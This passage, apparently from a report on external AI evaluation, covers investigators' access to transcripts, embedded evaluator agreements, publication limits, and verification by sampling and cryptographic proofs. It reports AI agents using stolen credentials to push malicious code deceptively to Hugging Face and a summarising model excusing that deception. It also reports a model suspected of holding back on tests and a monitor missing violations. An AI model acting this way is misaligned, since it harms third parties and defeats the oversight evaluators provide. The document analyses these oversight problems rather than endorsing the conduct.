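OpenAI first planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After Wijk and colleagues pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and added 1,196 transcripts, some of them duplicates, from a broader search for agents that had used the message board. The extra data helped the researchers correct mistakes. For example, they had thought that "PHASEONE", which appeared throughout the messages, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent that had handed out hundreds of assignments to the others.

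The researchers could not read everything because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. They used about $400,000 in free computing credits to have GPT-5.6 Sol search and summarize the data. Sol had also taken part in the incident, and it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description. The first summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second Sol agent, asked to review the case, suggested that the first summary may have been too harsh because the other agents had approved the code. The researchers spot-checked as much as they could but expect they missed some errors.

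The outside evaluators could not run the internal research model that had carried out most of the attack. OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it, and OpenAI's own researchers had no access either. The evaluators therefore could not change the conditions to see whether the model would have done something worse. The agreed scope also excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern. The Decoder reports that METR had asked for independent investigations to cover these points, including whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR acknowledged that such investigations could take weeks or months.

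In November 2026, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general said the attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A court can order a company to hand over internal documents, so a lawsuit may uncover records that evaluators couldn't negotiate access to. This would be slow, and the records would often be under confidentiality orders.

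### Access to recent models

METR had unusually good access to several companies' models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Each participating developer let METR test its most capable internal model with access to the raw chains of thought, and shared non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote each company a private report, and the company approved which non-public details could appear in the public report.

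The UK AI Security Institute has tested OpenAI's models before release, but with less dependable access. Missing reasoning summaries and a lack of time limited its work on GPT-6 Astra. It later received full reasoning traces, but OpenAI temporarily asked it to process them only with OpenAI's models, so it couldn't try another company's monitor. This meant it couldn't check whether shared blind spots explained why GPT-6.2 Astra, acting as the monitor, missed more violations when it saw the reasoning than when it didn't.

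Governments can also cut off an evaluator's access to foreign companies' models, even when those companies are willing to give it. In October 2026, the Trump administration lifted a block on sending American models to the Institute, which allowed the Institute to test them early again, according to TVN24's *Apel w sprawie AI. Pionierzy chcą nowego organu*.

Outside tests can still contradict a developer's. thezvi reports that OpenAI's biological tests found GPT-6.2 Astra slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra on some measures, while the outside evaluator Sequitur Research found large improvements. thezvi suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and held back, but scores alone can't confirm this. To confirm it, an evaluator would need at least the raw traces, and probably permission to retrain the model.

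OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) described third-party assessments as a way to confirm its safety claims or add evidence for them. After the Hugging Face attack, evaluators asked for a broader role. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether AI models work against their developers' intentions, gives three reasons to look inside the company. A model may do harm while only employees are using it, the risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures as well as on the model, and a model may recognise that it is being tested. Apollo wants "embedded" evaluators, who work inside the company with the same access as employees.

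OpenAI announced its first four embedded assessments on 16 November 2026.

| Evaluator | Subject | Access | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine control, and whether their reasoning would reveal it | Selected models, earlier versions and training data | Only agreed models, periods and questions |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions saved during the run, transcripts and monitoring records | One run |
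| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, with raw traces | No publication about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What activations reveal during training | Model internals | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside OpenAI. They can see code, datasets and records of some training, but OpenAI may withhold information for security, intellectual property or technical reasons, and it chooses which employees they can talk to (Infobae, *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos*, 2026). METR can set its own priorities within a single run. OpenAI acknowledged that this was narrower than METR's proposal for a broad survey of misbehaviour.

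Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September that evaluators would get access comparable to an employee's. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* points out that these terms don't provide it. The evaluators can't read the company's internal chat, and none of the four assessments examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. The three safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed also objected that the structure would make it easy to hide things. They know the company from the inside, though they were in dispute with it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* agrees that its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

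### Control over what evaluators publish

An evaluator may learn a great deal but be unable to share it. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that embedded evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" days later. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish (*Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*). The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. The talks also covered having company employees watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once.

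Both companies disputed at least part of the account. Anthropic told Reuters that the account didn't accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it kept the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports. OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports. It said it removes confidential information and that evaluators may disclose that it made major redactions. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

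The claims by unnamed sources are hard to check, but Reuters also saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Such clauses are normal in business, but they cause more trouble here because the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of risk. For example, the number of loops in GPT-6 Astra would interest a competitor and would also help show how much unwritten reasoning the model can do.

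In a public letter in September, evaluators listed their minimum conditions, including independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed it, among them Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Evaluators want this protection because developers decide whom to invite back. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

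Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents had influenced their decisions about drafting and redactions, though they stood by their conclusions. OpenAI limited them to 30 direct quotations from chains of thought. Their private report had over 100, so they paraphrased the rest. OpenAI also removed details such as the size of some agents' computing budgets. The report opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it. Such a statement helps readers, who can't otherwise tell a harmless redaction from a serious one, but they still have to trust the evaluators' judgement of what was important.

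The November agreements build on that arrangement. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affected its conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation with an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

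Transluce has editorial control of its report and will state which requests for access OpenAI declined. OpenAI isn't paying Transluce, but it provides computing power and workspace and has to approve the staff involved. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. This restriction matters because the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was internal-only, and under Transluce's terms the public could have learned very little about it. Transluce will give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can act on them, but outsiders won't know whether action was needed.

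### Verification without publication

A developer can let outside evaluators confirm information it won't publish. Embedded evaluators can confirm the most, because they can follow a surprising result from a trace to the training data and ask the people who built the system. But their findings depend on which training runs they see. Suppose a developer does ten runs and one produces a seriously misbehaving model. An evaluator who sees one run picked at random has a 10% chance of finding it. If the developer picks the run and knows which one produced the misbehaving model, the chance may be zero. METR's pilot reduces this problem by covering the largest run, an objective criterion, but its findings can't support claims about the other runs. Evaluators could ask to draw runs at random from a complete list.

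Short inspections on a developer's premises cost less and keep the data under the developer's control. An inspector can confirm what the records contain, but it is harder to confirm that they are complete. Wijk and colleagues partly solved this by taking 100 random messages from the message board and searching the transcripts for the action that posted each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their dataset had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. A company that had quietly removed some agents' transcripts would probably have failed this check, unless it had also removed their messages. Both sets of records came from OpenAI, though, and the method works best when an inspector can compare a company's records with someone else's. Hugging Face's own account of when it cut the agents off allowed such a comparison for one date.

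Evaluators also need to keep their test questions private. If a developer sees the questions, it can train on them, deliberately or by accident, and the next result will mean little. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that audits need to protect both sides, since outsiders will find it hard to trust an evaluator who has no privacy from the company under test. Secure computation can help by running the test without showing the developer the questions or the evaluator the model. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a confidential biosecurity test in which the secure computation took just over a minute, and quotes Google DeepMind researchers on another arrangement in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". Such tests can confirm a score but can't explain it, and the evaluator may not see the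 answers in enough detail to notice something unexpected.

The one-page White House accord, which President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed in September 2026, includes a promise to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". OpenAI presents its November assessments as part of keeping that promise. The accord is voluntary and doesn't specify what auditors may see, what they must check or whether they may publish. An audit can therefore confirm only what the company and its auditor have agreed to examine, and two companies could both claim to comply after very different audits.

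Common standards would make such audits easier to compare. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage launched in January 2026, has proposed four levels of assurance and argues that credible audits depend on deep access, according to MINT Research. But standards for access don't ensure that results mean much outside the settings in which evaluators test a model, and Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that this is very difficult to do. Evaluators have no record that shows how a model will behave next year, whereas an accountant can check a balance sheet against bank records.

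A regulator with legal powers can get access without the developer's consent. The Future of Life Institute welcomed rules that give the European Commission as much access to weights and infrastructure as a developer's own employees have, partly because the rules reduce the risk of long court battles over what the Commission may see. The Commission could then check more than the reports that companies must send it. It would still need staff who could make sense of the weights, and they would be unable to interpret any computation that the developer can't.

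Cryptography could make some checks possible without trusting the company or the inspector. A proof about a model would work roughly like this:

1. The developer calculates a hash of the model's weights, a short code that would change if anyone altered a single weight, and publishes it.
2. An auditor examines the weights on site and confirms that they produce the published hash.
3. The developer later attaches to an answer a mathematical proof that the model with that hash produced it. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights.

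This would confirm that customers are using the model that the auditor tested. In principle, a developer could also prove, without revealing the design, that a model's parameter count or opaque serial depth was below a limit. OpenAI could use such a proof to support its claim about Astra's depth, but it would first have to define the term.

A proof can't show that a model is safe, that its chain of thought reflects what determined its answer, or that the company isn't running a different model somewhere else. Producing a proof also takes far more computation than producing the answer, so proving every answer from a large model is impractical. Spot checks would be more realistic. If a developer secretly used an untested model for 5% of its answers, a regulator that demanded proofs for 60 answers, chosen at random after the developer had sent them, would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰)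 of catching at least one substitution.
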